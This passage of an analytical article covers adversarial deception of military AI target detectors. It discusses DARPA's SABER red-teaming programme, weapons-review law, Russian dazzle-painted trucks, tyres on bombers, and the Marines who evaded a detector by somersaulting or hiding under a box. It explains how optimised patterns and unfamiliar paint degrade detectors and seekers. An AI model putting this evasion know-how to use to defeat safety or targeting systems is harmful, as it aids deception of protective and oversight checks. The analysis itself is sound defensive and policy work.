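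SABER will measure weaknesses but not fix them. DARPA states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the developers. Participants in the exercises need a secret-level clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. The public documents contain plans but no results, and the most relevant findings may stay classified.

In Europe, published military work comes mainly from national institutes. Besides the TNO study, it includes camouflage simulations from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB and the Norwegian experiments on pictures of frigates. All of these studies tested digital images. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. They don't specify which attacks the tests should include or how well a system must perform.

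### What policy and law require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, comes close to requiring tests against patches, though it does not mention patches. Developers have to show through realistic testing that a weapon works as intended against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. The rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also requires new tests after later changes to the system, and retraining a detector on new footage should count as such a change.

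A printed pattern is a realistic countermeasure, since an enemy can make one cheaply and enemies have long used camouflage. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify how much the testers should know about the software. A developer could satisfy its wording by testing a few patches that the detector was trained on. The SAC and LGS results suggest that a weapon might pass that test and still fail against a pattern designed to defeat it.

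Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method for these reviews, and states rarely publish them. The protocol also lists camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses, so a review that assumes an undisguised enemy ignores a condition that states have reason to expect.

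For each attack, Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute recommends adversarial training, along with human supervision to catch errors that an adversarial attack causes. If nobody can supervise a drone in flight, its commander has to rely partly on earlier tests of the software. The protocol doesn't specify how reliable that software must be, or whether the tests must include attempts to deceive it.

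Civilian rules are more explicit. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to address threats including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, but it exempts systems made exclusively for military use.

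## Reports from the battlefield

Russian forces have painted trucks in black and white and laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers, apparently to confuse the image-recognition software in Ukrainian weapons. Both measures could work, because detectors often fail on objects that look different from those in their training images. But the public reports don't show that either one has saved a truck or bomber, and they contain no evidence that anyone optimised the patterns against a model.

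### Striped trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply routes. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on *The Telegraph*, reports that attacks 30 to 180 km behind the front line quadrupled between February and May. The US-made Hornet was one of the main weapons. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says AI helps these drones operate despite heavy electronic warfare.

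On 30 May the website Defense Express reported a KamAZ army truck painted in a black-and-white pattern (Khomenko, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*). More pictures followed within days. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) found KamAZ and Ural trucks with two kinds of pattern, broad, mostly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered nearly everything, including the wheels and tyres. He could not tell whether the patterns included black paint or only white over the usual dark green.

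RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a later version of the pattern. But Newdick had pictures of both by 1 June, so the two designs may come from different units.

Russian military Telegram channels said the stripes were an attempt to make the trucks harder for AI-assisted drones to identify, according to a social media post that appears in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026).

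### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

Geert De Cubber, the Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, told RFE/RL how the paint might work. A detector learns from labelled images which colours, textures and shapes go with each label. For a Russian army truck, obvious cues include forest-green paint and the letter "Z". If the training images contain no striped trucks, he said, the stripes would certainly affect the detector's performance.

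Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, calls such a truck "out of distribution", meaning it is unlike the images used to train the detector. The detector's response is hard to predict. The score for "truck" might fall from 0.85 to 0.3, which would hide the vehicle at a threshold of 0.5, or it might fall only to 0.8 because the cab, wheels and cargo bed still have their usual shapes.

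The designer of an adversarial patch optimises its pattern, but the people who painted the Russian trucks apparently made one guess. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on a car's roof lowered the objectness score much less than an optimised one did. The comparison is loose because the Russian paint covers the whole truck, not only the roof.

Russia would need the Hornet's detector, or a good substitute, to optimise paint against the drone. Russian forces have captured a Hornet and taken it apart, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They could still optimise a pattern against a public detector and hope that it also works against the Hornet. Exact copies of one irregular design on many trucks would be a sign of this.

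Some Ukrainian analysts think the idea makes little sense, according to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. They point out that the "dazzle" paint on First World War warships was meant to mislead people using optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works on different principles. They are right that the ships are not evidence about detectors, but De Cubber's argument doesn't depend on the ships. It applies to any paint that is missing from the training images.

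One advantage of broad stripes over a finely detailed patch is that they remain visible from farther away. With the hypothetical camera used earlier, a stripe 30 cm wide spans five pixels at 100 metres and one pixel at 500 metres. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the stripes at 500 metres blend into an even grey, and the truck would have an unusual colour but no pattern.

### Tyres on bombers

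Russia had already tried to change how its aircraft look from above. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. A Su-34 combat jet was later seen covered with tyres too.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were most likely a defence against weapons that compare the view ahead with stored pictures. Ukraine had recently begun to use cruise missiles with infrared imaging seekers. A simple way to make such a comparison is to calculate the correlation between the stored picture *T* and the camera image *I*:

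$$r=\frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(T_i-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2\,\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)^2}}$$

Here *i* runs over the pixels, and the bars stand for averages. A perfect match gives *r* = 1. A row of six pixels across a pale wing might have four bright pixels, with one pixel of dark tarmac at each end. If tyres turn two of the bright pixels dark, *r* falls from 1 to 0.5, and a weapon that requires at least 0.7 would reject the match. Real seekers use more elaborate methods, but they also depend on the wing looking roughly as it does in the stored picture.

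Unlike ink, tyres can also change an infrared image, because rubber and aluminium warm up and cool down differently. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, an early report on the practice, suggested that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature, but said their effectiveness was unknown. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against small drones, and it is possible that they do both.

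In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, and later articles have done the same. But Moore did not mention Russia in that passage or cite a test. She called the tyres the "classic unclassified example" of a change that breaks a model. Her remark is good evidence that US military technologists know of the problem, but weak evidence about what happened at Engels-2.

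Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac there. These work the other way round, by giving a weapon false targets.

### Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes an informal test of how a detection system handled unfamiliar appearances in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard the story from Phil Root, an official at DARPA. Engineers spent six days training the system on a group of Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the system and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

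The somersaults are the most informative part. A somersaulting Marine stays in full view, but the system still missed him, presumably because it had learned what people look like when they walk. The box is less informative because it hides most of the person, so even a very good detector might have little visual information to use. A human guard would have noticed any of these approaches at once.

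If the eight attempts had been independent, eight successes would make a true success rate below about 69 percent unlikely, by the same reasoning that Shrestha and colleagues applied to failures. But some of the Marines moved in pairs, so the attempts weren't independent. The story also doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked up normally that day, and six days of footage of one group is very little training data. Large public training collections at least include examples of people crouching, falling and carrying boxes.

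### Retraining and repainting

If a detector misses striped trucks because they are unfamiliar, its developer can retrain it on labeled pictures of them. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images, after which Russia could change the paint and the developer would have to start again.

So the outcome depends partly on which side adapts faster. Moore complained that a model might receive updates only twice a year. If it takes six months to adjust a model to tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. At the same event, the moderator cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. Central Command was therefore about to test tools that would let its own staff label new images and retrain a model without an engineer beside them. It had chosen five of the roughly 100 companies that applied to take part.

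Ukraine's developers work much closer to the fighting. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to give specifics. In July Infobae carried a Spanish translation of an article from *The Economist* in which Brave1 claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster. Neither article says whether anyone had retrained the Hornet's detector on striped trucks, or how well it performed afterwards.

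Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment. They could, for example, render a truck in thousands of random paint schemes, so that paint no longer helps predict the label and the detector has to rely on the truck's shape. This might also work against patterns that nobody has painted yet, although Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless variety. Optimised patterns are harder to defend against, because a designer with access to the retrained detector can search for its remaining weaknesses.

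Training a detector to ignore paint may also make it flag more civilian trucks. Soldiers and civilians both drive KamAZ trucks, and army green is one of the few visible differences between military and civilian ones. RFE/RL notes that military and civilian vehicles share some of the roads under attack.

The developer could instead train the detector to search for stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, as Newdick points out, so the paint could become a way to identify them. Russia could respond by painting decoys or wrecks.

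The patterns have since spread to other equipment. According to the *Economist* article, some Russian drones now have dazzle paint too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. In August someone photographed a small anti-submarine ship of Russia's Baltic Fleet at Kronstadt with red walls and rectangular windows painted on its side. Focus' *Скрывают от ИИ* (2026) describes another ship with jagged black and white lines.

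The painted windows are closer to ordinary camouflage than to dazzle, since they make the ship look like the buildings behind it. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst, had already noted stripes and chequered patterns on ships at Kronstadt. In Kiến Thức's *Tàu chiến Nga sơn ngụy trang thành tòa nhà*, he suggests they are meant to confuse vision software and drone operators, who often have only low-resolution video. Defense Express doubts that the building disguise would do much against thermal cameras and modern recognition software, according to UNN's *The Russians disguised a Baltic Fleet vessel as coastal houses* (2026). Focus cites another Ukrainian outlet as saying that nobody has tested the ship camouflage in combat.

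### Operators and thermal cameras

A black-and-white truck stands out against a field or a road far more than a green one, which is a drawback when a person is watching the video. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his forces would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He has a strong incentive to say so and gave no figures, but he is probably right about any drone whose pilot chooses the target by eye.

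The Hornet is a less clear case. Its software may flag targets for the operator, and accounts differ on whether it can also choose them itself. Lrytas calls the targeting semi-autonomous and says the developers trained the software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), the manufacturer doesn't publish even the drone's general specifications.

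The paint's effect depends on this division of work between operator and software. If one operator supervises several drones and looks closely only when the software flags something, a truck that the software misses could drive past unnoticed, however garish its paint. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for the search phase, before anyone has chosen a target. But if the operator watches a single video feed throughout, the paint makes the truck easier to find.

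Most of the pattern disappears in a thermal image, so it is also much less conspicuous. Defense Express remarked that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Fast Company (2026) calls a dazzle-painted truck thermally identical to any other. That is roughly true at night, but strong sunlight heats black paint more than white, as Long and colleagues found with their printed boards, so faint stripes might appear on a sunny day. Those stripes would not hide a hot engine or exhaust.

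In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the British think tank RUSI says the paint's effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines visible-light and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint comes with thermal camouflage. None of this is public for the Hornet.

### Why the losses don't settle the question

Russian losses rose steeply after the stripes appeared. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 12,867 Russian fuel vehicles and fuel tanks in June 2026, compared with 3,395 in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026). These totals come from one side in the war, also reflect a much larger drone campaign, and don't separate striped trucks from green ones, so they don't show that the paint failed.

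Photographs and strike videos are also a poor sample. People photograph striped trucks because they look strange, so the photographs are little evidence of how many there are. Drone units publish their hits, but they have no hit to publish when a detector misses a truck and the drone flies on. Even a burnt-out striped truck doesn't show that the detector recognised it, since a pilot may have found it by eye or the drone may have been aiming at the vehicle in front.

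Counting wrecks to test whether the paint works would take far more data than the public has. Tochnyi, an open-source intelligence group, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Nobody outside the Russian army knows what share of the trucks on those roads was striped, but suppose it was 5 percent. If the paint had no effect, six or seven of the 130 vehicles would be striped on average, and if it halved the risk, about three. Even if the paint were useless, three or fewer would be striped about 11 percent of the time by chance.

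Navies in the First World War kept much better records and still could not establish whether dazzle paint protected their ships. Fast Company cites a British analysis from 1918 in which submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 percent of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12 percent. Yet among ships hit by torpedoes, 43 percent of the painted ones sank, compared with 54 percent of the others. The painted ships may have differed in size, speed or route, and any of these could have produced either result. American figures look more favourable, with 78 unpainted merchant ships sunk and only 18 painted ones, but they mean little without the number of ships of each kind at sea. Similarly, if Russian commanders paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, striped trucks could suffer heavier losses even if the paint works.

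The drones' records would be much more useful than wrecks. For each pass over a truck, a log would need to show the paint, the distance, the light, the type of camera, the detector's score, and whether the software or the operator noticed the truck first. The passes in which the software missed the truck matter most, and someone would have to find them by reviewing the video. Comparing scores before and after retraining would show how long a pattern stays useful. Ukraine may well have such records, but publishing them would show Russia which paint to use.

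Researchers elsewhere could run a simpler trial with a striped truck, a green one and one in a plain but unusual colour, all filmed on the same flights. The third truck would show whether the stripes do anything beyond making the vehicle unfamiliar. For a standard test with a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, the number of independent passes over each truck is roughly

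$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates for two of the trucks. If the stripes cut detection from 80 to 60 percent, about 80 passes over each truck would be enough. A cut from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290. Thousands of frames from a single pass would not do instead, because they are not independent. A trial like this would measure what stripes do to public detectors, and the Hornet's detector, which its developers trained on footage from this war, might respond quite differently.
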